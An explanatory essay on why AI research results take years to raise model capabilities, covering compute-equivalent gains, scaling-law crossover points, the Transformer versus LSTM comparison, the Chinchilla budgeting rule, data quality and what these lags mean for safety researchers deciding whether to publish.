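# Why capability effects of research results arrive late

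## What it means for a capability effect to arrive late

Research results in artificial intelligence often appear years before they make any AI system more capable. Scholars have studied similar lags in medicine and manufacturing for decades. The lag in AI also interests safety researchers, who may want to know before they publish whether a result will later strengthen the systems that worry them.

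The mixture of experts, a neural network design, shows how long the wait can be. A conventional network uses all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every input. A mixture of experts contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that selects which experts process each input. The idea dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) described a version whose gate switches on only a few experts out of thousands, so a network can hold many more parameters with little extra arithmetic. They wrote that no earlier work of this kind had shown massive improvements. Their lowest-computation model beat the best published score on a standard test of predicting news text, using 6% of the computation and the same number of passes over the data.

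*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) also set a goal of training a model with a trillion parameters, but had not yet reached it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus et al., 2021) reached that size four years later and trained smaller models up to seven times faster. In July 2025, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* described the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts and cited the 2017 paper. The time that mixtures of experts took to matter could reasonably be put at 26 years (from the method's introduction in 1991 to 2017), eight years (2017 to 2025), four years (2017 to 2021), or no time at all, if counted from the 2017 paper to its own experiment.

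### Results, effects and four dates

A research result is a method, measurement or finding published in enough detail for other people to use. A capability effect is an increase in what AI systems can do, or a fall in the cost of doing it, that a research result helped to cause. The delay is the time from the result's publication to its capability effect, so a discovery that a company keeps to itself has no delay.

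Publication is usually easy to date. The effect is harder, because three later events all have some claim to be it. Somebody, perhaps the original authors, demonstrates in an experiment that the method brings a large gain. A developer uses the method in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at that date. And outsiders find out about that use, from a technical report or a leak. An invented timeline shows how far apart these can lie:

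| Date | Event | Delay if one stops counting here |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | A university group publishes a training method and reports a small improvement | |
| January 2021 | Another group demonstrates a large gain | 1 year |
| January 2023 | A company uses the method in a frontier model and tells nobody | 3 years |
| January 2025 | The company describes the method in a technical report | 5 years |

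All the figures in the last column are correct. A historian who works from company reports would get five years and might conclude that developers are slow to pick up ideas, even though this developer had already been using the method for two years. The order can also change, because a company may be the first to find the large gain, inside its own frontier model, and the public demonstration then comes later or never.

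Actual cases are hard to date because developers can use a research result long before outsiders can see that they have. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of the model's architecture, size, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety. A reader could not tell whether GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. So the 2025 statement about Gemini only shows that a frontier developer had adopted the design by then, and the first use may have come years earlier. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) documents how disclosure has declined. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3, but readers have to piece together information about the GPT-5 models from system cards, launch posts and model pages.

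*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models whose developers had described their training at length. Barnett acknowledges that this choice leaves out methods that closed companies invented for themselves, as well as follow-up experiments in which later researchers showed that a method still works at scale.

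Medical researchers have not agreed on an end date for measuring how long research takes to have an effect. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured lags in health research and found few of them comparable. Three estimates came out at 17 years, but they did not confirm one another because each covered a different part of the process. One study in the review started from highly cited papers and traced each treatment back to its first description. The median lag from that description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, while the lag to first use in humans ranged from 0 to 28 years. These choices matter for policy because the estimated health return on British cardiovascular research was 13% a year with an assumed lag of 10 years, but 6% with a lag of 25. A delay quoted for an AI method should also be treated with suspicion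 if no end date is given.

### Measuring the effect

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data, which produces a base model. Post-training is any further training that changes how the base model behaves, such as the reinforcement learning from human feedback that OpenAI applied to GPT-4. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP. Barnett estimated that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, used 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took the budget of a single notable model in 2023 to be 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 300 times as much.

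More compute makes a model better in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, parameters or data grow. A common form is

L(C) = L<sub>0</sub> + a · C<sup>−b</sup>

where L is the error, C the training compute, L<sub>0</sub> a floor that no amount of compute will get below, and a and b numbers fitted to experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured b at 0.093 for small Transformers. With that value, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, so improvement through compute alone is steady and expensive.

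Researchers can compare new methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the training compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to reach some level of error and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, the gain is 4. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) instead took a model trained with compute C, added an improvement, and estimated the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to do equally well. They defined the gain as C′/C. The two procedures agree if the gain is the same at every level of compute, but sometimes it varies.

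The measure grew out of earlier work on image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) held performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 researchers could reach that level with 44 times less compute.

A single number can't fully describe a gain, though, because the size of the gain depends on the baseline and the task. The mixture of experts used about 17 times less computation than the older model it beat in 2017 and trained up to seven times faster than its rivals in 2021, yet Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on the literature, credit it with only about a twofold gain over an otherwise modern Transformer. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would,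 but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. Gains are even harder to measure for abilities that no earlier system had, because someone has to estimate how much larger the old system would have needed to be. Hernandez and Brown guess that an older game-playing method might have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more than that, to play Go at the level of the system that first mastered it.

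### Four causes, and delays that are only apparent

Why do effects come late? Four causes account for most of the known cases:

- Some gains appear only at sufficient scale, either because a method's advantage grows with training compute or because the method needs a model that is already capable.
- Some results lack a complement, which is another input, such as hardware, data or a second invention, without which they have little effect.
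- Some matter only after recombination, when somebody joins them to a method developed separately for a different purpose.
- Some wait on commercial timing, because a company finds them too expensive for now, postpones a release or keeps its use of them secret.

These causes of delay overlap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as there is training compute to exploit them, which makes compute a complement. The mixture of experts faced several obstacles at once. Shazeer and colleagues blamed the poor record of earlier attempts at sparse networks on processors that handle arithmetic much faster than branching, slow connections between machines, and datasets too small to make full use of a very large network.

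Unlike the other items on the list, secrecy delays only public knowledge of an effect. When a company uses a method without disclosing it, its model has already improved, so recognition is late. An effect is late when no system improves until later. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether a competent group, with the resources available on the day of publication, could have found the gain by looking for it. If so, only recognition was late. By this test, the 1991 idea had a late effect, because nobody then had the machines or the data for thousands of experts. The 2017 version had a measurable effect when it came out, and some of the attention it drew afterwards was late recognition of that effect.

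Citations don't reliably show which of the two has happened. Bibliometricians call a paper that gets few citations for years and then many a "sleeping beauty", but the later citations may come because the world has changed or because someone finally explained the paper well. Morris and colleagues mention a study of statistical techniques in medicine in which a paper on a new technique took four to six years to get 25 citations. An expository article could get 500 in the same time.

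Some cases are hard to classify with this test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase in compute on many benchmarks, without further training. This was an immediate effect of inventing the prompt, but part of it was also a late effect of the earlier methods used to pre-train the model, which had gone unnoticed until then. How to count such a gain is probably a matter of convention. Either way, tests on the day of a model's release give a lower bound on what past research has made possible. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous.

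### When a gain has no single owner

The words "helped to cause" in the definition of a capability effect don't specify how much of a gain to credit to each result, and this can be hard to determine. Suppose one group publishes method A in 2016 and another publishes method B in 2022. Neither method does anything alone, but together they produce a gain of 4. Removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so each is responsible for 100% of the effect, and the shares add up to 200%.

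Epidemiologists know this problem well. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that removing any one of several jointly necessary causes may prevent a given heart attack. Crediting one of them is therefore often arbitrary, and the separate fractions of disease attributed to high blood pressure, cholesterol and other causes usually sum to more than 100%.

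In machine learning, one method can depend on another to work. Hernandez and Brown traced a 25-fold gain in image recognition to an architecture called ShuffleNet. When they removed batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, they could not get the network to learn at all, though they suspected that a more careful starting point would have fixed this. Methods can also partly duplicate each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements to language models one by one and multiplied the results, which predicted a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements produced a gain of only 7.9.

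One can still divide the credit by rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to split progress in image recognition between algorithms, compute and data. The method averages what each ingredient contributes over every order in which they could be added. Applied to logarithms, because gains multiply, it assigns A and B a factor of 2 each. The division is fair, but the equality comes from the rule, and no experiment could confirm it.

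The same event counts as a six-year delay for A and no delay for B. The last ingredient to arrive always seems to take effect immediately, and the people who supplied it will tend to get both the credit and the blame.

### Why safety researchers ask

A capability externality is a capability effect of work done for another purpose, usually safety. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook chapter, warns that safety research may unintentionally accelerate capabilities, and advises researchers to watch for such externalities and favour work that advances safety more. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll about research priorities in AI reliability and security, feared that work on forecasting new capabilities would help produce them, which could offset the work's safety benefits.

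Following the advice requires a researcher to see the externality. Suppose a group tests a safety method on a small model, finds no change in general performance, and publishes. The measurement may be sound but too early, because the hardware or second method needed for a capability gain does not exist yet. Levine's remedy for the attribution problem helps a little. It is to ask what a specific intervention would change, rather than what share of some future gain belongs to the paper. Here, the group could ask whether holding the paper back for two years would make anyone's model weaker, and for how long. If another team is about to publish the same idea, the delay may change almost nothing. Erring on the side of silence also has a downside, since nearly any useful finding about AI systems could conceivably help someone build better ones.

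A careful test at publication could most easily mislead when a result's effect depends on model scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. A safety group with a modest budget that found one would record a loss of performance on small models and have no reason to hesitate before publishing.

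## Algorithms whose advantage grows with training compute

A method can make small models worse and large ones better if its error starts above a rival's but falls faster as training compute grows. The two methods perform equally well at some compute budget, and the new method's advantage grows beyond that point. If nobody can yet afford that much compute, the capability effect is delayed. The length of the delay depends on the two methods' scaling laws and on how quickly training budgets are growing.

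### Where two scaling laws cross

Part of a language model's error comes from the text itself, because nobody could predict every next word. This is the floor L<sub>0</sub> in a scaling law, and it should be the same for any two methods tested on the same data. The error above the floor is the reducible error. Suppose it follows a power law for both methods:

old method: a<sub>1</sub> · C<sup>−α<sub>1</sub></sup>

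new method: a<sub>2</sub> · C<sup>−α<sub>2</sub></sup>

The exponent α sets how fast the error falls as compute C grows, and the coefficient a sets how high it starts. Let the new method have the larger exponent (α<sub>2</sub> > α<sub>1</sub>) and also the larger coefficient (a<sub>2</sub> > a<sub>1</sub>). Setting the two expressions equal and collecting the powers of C gives C<sup>α<sub>2</sub>−α<sub>1</sub></sup> = a<sub>2</sub>/a<sub>1</sub>, so the methods draw level at

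C\* = (a<sub>2</sub>/a<sub>1</sub>)<sup>1/(α<sub>2</sub>−α<sub>1</sub>)</sup>

C\* is the crossover point, the training compute above which a new method outperforms the old one. It is extremely sensitive to the difference between the exponents because that difference is in a denominator. If the new coefficient is twice the old one and the exponents differ by 0.05, the crossover comes at 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million FLOP. Halving the difference to 0.025 moves the crossover to 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion FLOP.

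The compute-equivalent gain also becomes a function of compute. Let f(C) be the factor by which the new method cuts the bill when the old method would use C. The new method then reaches the same error with C/f(C):

a<sub>1</sub> · C<sup>−α<sub>1</sub></sup> = a<sub>2</sub> · (C/f(C))<sup>−α<sub>2</sub></sup>

Solving for f(C), and using C\* to replace the coefficients, leaves

f(C) = (C/C\*)<sup>1−α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>2</sub></sup>

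Below the crossover, f(C) is less than 1, and a value of 0.5 means that the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one. If the exponents are equal, the curves never cross and the gain is the same at every budget. Researchers call such a method scale-invariant. A scale-dependent method's gain changes with training compute.

### From a gain to a waiting time

Suppose the largest training runs now use C<sub>0</sub> and grow by a factor g each year. A gain of G requires a budget of C\* · G<sup>1/k</sup>, where k = 1 − α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>2</sub>, and the frontier reaches that budget after

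t = ln(C\* · G<sup>1/k</sup> / C<sub>0</sub>) / ln g

years. For an invented example, let α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>2</sub> be 0.6, the crossover 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and the frontier 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP on the day of publication. For growth, take the 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues use for the budgets of notable models.

| Gain | Budget at which it appears (FLOP) | Years after publication |
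|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (a loss) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 0 |
| 1 (crossover) | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5.7 |
| 100 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.8 |

A tenfold gain takes 5.7 years to reach the frontier, and about four of those years come after the crossover. So even a researcher who knew C\* exactly would have to decide how large a gain matters before predicting a date.

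The time to a tenfold gain depends heavily on the inputs. It would be 9.8 years if the exponents were closer together, with a ratio of 0.8, and 11.6 years if budgets only doubled each year. If budgets stopped growing, the tenfold gain would never come. The time also depends on the definition of the gain. Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, the exponent is α<sub>2</sub>/α<sub>1</sub> − 1, and the same hypothetical method shows a tenfold gain after 4.1 years.

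Often a paper's experiments are below the threshold while frontier training runs are already above it, a case the analysis so far has excluded. Suppose a university group tests the same hypothetical method with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP when companies are already training with 10<sup>22</sup>. The group finds that the method needs 16 times as much compute as the old one, but a company that tried it at its own scale would immediately find a 16-fold saving. The effect is therefore available at once but recognized late. The formula can't be used to predict this delay, because it depends on whether somebody with a large budget tries a method that did worse than the old one in its own paper, and no longer on compute growth.

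### Transformers against the networks they replaced

Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with compute in real language models. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component with an older alternative and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They ran these on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The gains were small. A newer activation function, which shapes the signal inside each layer, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions and 1.87 for moving the step that normalises signals. The popular Adam family of optimizers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes, was 1.67 times as efficient as plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. When the team reverted four components together to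 imitate a 2017 Transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, although the separate measurements had implied a factor of 3.55.

None of that comes close to the progress that other researchers had estimated from historical models. The team therefore compared whole architectures at a range of sizes. Before 2017 the standard choice for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one word after another and carries a memory forward. A Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits parallel hardware but costs more as passages get longer. The team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The fitted curves were:

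| Architecture | Coefficient a | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformer has both the larger coefficient and the larger exponent, as in the derivation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. But the old and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the team treats the changes made after 2017 as scale-invariant.

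Putting these fits into the crossover formula gives a C\* of roughly 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. This estimate is loose because the fits begin at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, but it is far below the compute anyone was using in 2017. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of the smaller of the two translation models in the original Transformer paper at 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The best rival model for English to French had used 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. From this and a similar comparison for the larger model, they estimate that the Transformer was already equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in training compute when it appeared.

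The Transformer was already past its crossover when it was introduced, so it was useful immediately, but its advantage grew later as training budgets rose. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, their estimate rises to 352-fold, even for a Transformer whose developers split their compute budget badly.

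When an algorithm's advantage grows with training compute, the gains can look like a stream of new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, describes a hypothetical world in which Transformers replace LSTMs in 2018 and nothing is invented afterwards. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 because models get larger, a historian who credits everything beyond raw compute to algorithms will report tenfold algorithmic progress for that period. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own curves. A series of ever larger Transformers of one fixed design improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. By the LSTM comparison, a single paper from 2017 was still producing new capability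 effects in 2023.

### A budgeting rule that failed only at large scale

Developers with a fixed amount of training compute must also choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, and they trained Chinchilla that way. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake to the small models used in the experiments, parameters that Kaplan's team had left out of its count, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of every training run.

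Gundlach and colleagues worked out what the correction was worth at each budget, assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is true and that developers had been following Kaplan's rule. With C in FLOP, the gain is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10<sup>−20</sup> · C · (28,737.9/C<sup>0.2482</sup> + 20.337/C<sup>0.0756</sup>)<sup>6.512</sup>

The formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
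|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.1 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.0 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.8 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.4 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 18 |

The two rules recommend similar models around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and the penalty for using the old rule grows with compute above that. Unlike in the Transformer case, none of the model's own exponents changed, and the new rule was never worse. But a team testing at 10<sup>19</sup> or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would have seen almost no benefit from switching to it.

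*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that somebody caught it fairly soon after they did. The search was also expensive because it required many large training runs. If this is right, the delay came before the discovery. Once Hoffmann's team had published, any developer with a large enough budget could use the rule in its next run, so a gain at the frontier was possible almost immediately.

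How much the correction contributed is uncertain. For many models, outsiders don't know how the developers divided their compute, so Gundlach and colleagues make no causal claim.

### How far to trust the extrapolated total

Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the estimated efficiency gains for a training budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and got a total of 3,360-fold. They used factors of 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for all the scale-invariant changes, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the same decade of research may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

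The measurements behind this total stop around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but the claim concerns models trained with about a hundred thousand times more compute. Even the 29-fold gap seems to be partly extrapolated. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment, the largest LSTM used about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but according to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need around 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to reach a reducible error of 2.5.

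The team tested how sensitive the total gain is to the fitted exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which leaves the coefficients alone and so also disturbs the fit where there are data, gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain in both tests, so their share is more robust than the total. The share is also the figure that matters for delay, because it implies that most of the improvement was unavailable at small budgets, whatever its exact size.

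Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of the study, points out that scale dependence may itself depend on scale. Two curves that diverge between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP could run parallel by 10<sup>20</sup>. Only larger experiments would show this, not sensitivity tests on the existing curves, and the team had little compute (the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors).

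A second doubt is that the comparison may pit a well-tuned method against a neglected one, since engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked that one LSTM layer did better than two at every size. They also dropped a regularisation technique that earlier LSTM recipes had recommended, which cut the error of a small test model from 6.5 to 5.9. An improvement that large from a single setting suggests that there may be more to find. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents, and they cite the precedent of SGD, which researchers long thought inherently inferior to Adam for training Transformers until someone found settings that closed most of the gap.

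A better-tuned LSTM with the same exponent would shrink the Transformer's gain at every budget, but the gain would still grow with compute. An LSTM with a steeper exponent would undermine the result. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2021 study of speech models that also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. This gives the result some support, although other studies have found that architecture makes little difference to exponents.

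The total also falls short of an older estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues list better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, many small inventions and errors in their own exponents as possible sources of the gap. The older figure may also be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that a statistical bias could have inflated it by about a factor of ten, which would be enough to account for the whole gap. The older estimate is therefore too uncertain for the comparison to show much.

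### Watching a method approach its crossover

The LSTM experiments compare methods at compute budgets above their crossover. Sanderson and colleagues came closer to testing methods below one. They sorted well-known improvements into compute-independent methods, which help about equally at all budgets, and compute-dependent methods, which help little or even do harm at low budgets but help a lot at high ones. Then they trained small language models of two sizes with nanoGPT, a compact open-source training program, adding some methods from each group.

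Together, the compute-independent methods gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse, but in the larger model their compute-equivalent gain was about level with the baseline.

The formula predicts this result for a budget just short of C\*, and the result shows that a published, widely used method can look like a mistake in a small experiment. But the tests cover only two sizes, too few to establish a curve. They show the penalty shrinking to nothing, and the claim that the gain keeps growing after that is based on how these methods perform in large models elsewhere.

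Deciding which algorithms count as compute-dependent is also partly a matter of judgment. Sanderson and colleagues include sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier words, because it helps with very long passages, which usually take a lot of compute to process. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it is not the same as measuring two exponents. A developer with a modest budget and very long documents might benefit from sparse attention immediately.

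### Better data as a rival explanation

Some researchers think algorithms of either kind get too much credit. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observes that Qwen3, a Chinese model family released in 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to training data, which developers now aimed much more closely at the tasks people care about and measure. If he is right, the steady progress of those years reflects developers buying, filtering and generating better text, rather than old algorithms taking effect late.

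Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with equal compute to see where the gains come from. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) reported almost exactly this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text, and they trained combinations of the two with budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Error on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better model recipes a factor of 3.7.

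The result contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies only partly overlap. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is that of GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. They also searched for the best split between parameters and text for every combination, so Kaplan's rule didn't weaken any of their models. Their comparison therefore leaves out both of the changes that make up 88% of the other study's total. For the remaining changes, the two studies roughly agree that modifying the Transformer since its early years has brought modest gains at small scale.

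Gundlach and colleagues also trained all their models on one body of web text and tested how well they predicted more of it, so the experiments could not measure the benefit of text chosen to teach useful skills.

Researchers disagree about what explains recent progress. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose advantage depends on ever more compute. But Patel and Han warn that their own method undervalues model research. In their view, much of its contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing instability, memory shortages and severe slowdowns.

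The advantage of a stability fix of this kind changes more abruptly with scale than any power law. The old method works nearly as well as the new one with little compute, but fails outright at some larger size. Beyond that size, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues saw a hint of this in their experiments. Using SGD reduced compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.67 in their ablation, but they found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD once they processed more than 128 passages at a time. An early paper about such a fix could accurately report a small gain, or none.

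### Gains that shrink

The same algebra describes methods whose advantage shrinks as compute grows. If the new method has a smaller coefficient and a smaller exponent than the old one, the exponent in f(C) is negative, and the new method is better below the crossover and worse above it. Consider an invented optimizer that halves the compute needed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, with α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>2</sub> equal to 1.1. Its gain falls from a factor of 2 to 1.6 at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 1.3 at 10<sup>20</sup> and about 1 at 10<sup>21</sup>, where it no longer saves any compute. A paper that tested the optimizer at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would report a twofold saving that developers training at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP or more would not get.

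Researchers usually tune and compare optimizers on small models, so they could miss an advantage that grows with training compute. In the runs by Gundlach and colleagues, however, Adam and SGD had nearly the same scaling exponents, so Adam's advantage stayed about constant over the range of compute they could test.

The better evidence for fading gains comes from research on training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a study of data filtering, the practice of discarding low-quality text before training. Filtering helped at small compute budgets, but its advantage shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter. Patel and Han describe a likely mechanism. A small model has little capacity, so every poor document displaces something useful. A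 large model can absorb nearly everything, but it needs so much text that a strictly filtered collection runs short. Its developers must then show it the same documents dozens of times, which does more harm than training once on a larger, messier collection. The twelvefold advantage of better data at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP may therefore be smaller for frontier models.

People who train the largest models seem to regularly encounter gains that fade with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Individual cases can be hard to classify, though. In Patel and Han's experiments, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat that of GPT-2 at every budget up to 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP but lost at 10<sup>19</sup>. Patel and Han suspect that this apparent crossover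 comes from noise in their tests, since NeoX still predicted text better.

When a safety researcher is deciding whether to publish, a gain that fades with scale leads to the opposite error from one that grows. The researcher sees a capability gain in a small experiment and may withhold a useful result to avoid a capability externality that would never reach a frontier model.

### Researchers look for what they can use

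If gains can wait years for compute, there might be a large stock of published methods that are still below their crossover points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt this, in an appendix on what scale dependence would mean for forecasts. Economists often write AI capabilities as C = A · T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. (C stands for capabilities here, not compute.) In this model a better algorithm helps immediately and in proportion. The appendix contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

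C = min(A, T) · T

The smaller of A and T now limits the benefit from algorithms. Suppose both equal 100 in arbitrary units, so that capabilities are 100 × 100 = 10,000. If a breakthrough raises A to 1,000, capabilities stay at 10,000 because T is still 100. Once training compute also reaches 1,000, capabilities are 1,000,000, compared with 100,000 under the old algorithm. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, this full tenfold gain arrives 1.6 years after the breakthrough. If compute had stayed at 100, capabilities would have stayed at 10,000 however good the algorithms became.

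If the advantage of some algorithms grows with training compute, people might already know the designs for far more capable systems but lack the machines to run them. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask why this doesn't seem to have happened. They answer that researchers have little reason to look for algorithms they lack the compute to run, and no way to check any they find. Perhaps the successful methods of the past decade favoured large scale because compute was growing and people looked for methods that could use the next generation of machines. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

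The appendix presents this conjecture as one possible explanation. It fits the two best-documented cases, in which the methods were useful as soon as they appeared. The Transformer already outperformed the alternatives, and the Chinchilla rule was published at about the time training budgets had grown enough for the old rule's errors to matter. If most methods are like these, the long wait in the invented example is uncommon, and a gain is usually visible from the start, although most of it comes later. These cases are subject to selection bias, however, because a method that looked bad at the scale of its first test may have gone unpublished or been forgotten, and no study of successful methods would find it.

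Growing compute also makes such methods easier to discover. Forethought considers a hypothetical in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a clumsy version would then beat the LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it for long. Withholding a scale-dependent result therefore gains a group less time as budgets rise, because its rivals need less skill and luck to find it.

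Late discovery also makes the delay appear shorter. Suppose the invented method had gone unpublished until a developer found it independently 5.7 years later. The developer's first experiment at the frontier would have shown the tenfold gain. The gain would have become available on the same date as before, but the delay from publication would have been zero instead of 5.7 years.

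## Methods that work only on sufficiently capable models

Some published methods improve results only when applied to a sufficiently capable model. Prompting methods change only the text the model receives, and many post-training methods reinforce things the model already does some of the time. Both do little if the base model never produces the desired behaviour, so a method that does nothing for a weak model can greatly improve a strong one. A new architecture has to pass its crossover point in pre-training, but developers can apply these methods to a finished model, so the gain may come within weeks of a capable model appearing.

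### How often a weak model earns a reward

Developers now train models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer (or, for code, those that pass the tests) and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, but if the model never samples a correct one, it gets no reward to learn from, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes in its review of the subject.

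Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts earns a reward is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>64</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt, p | Chance of at least one reward | Average number of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 3.2 |

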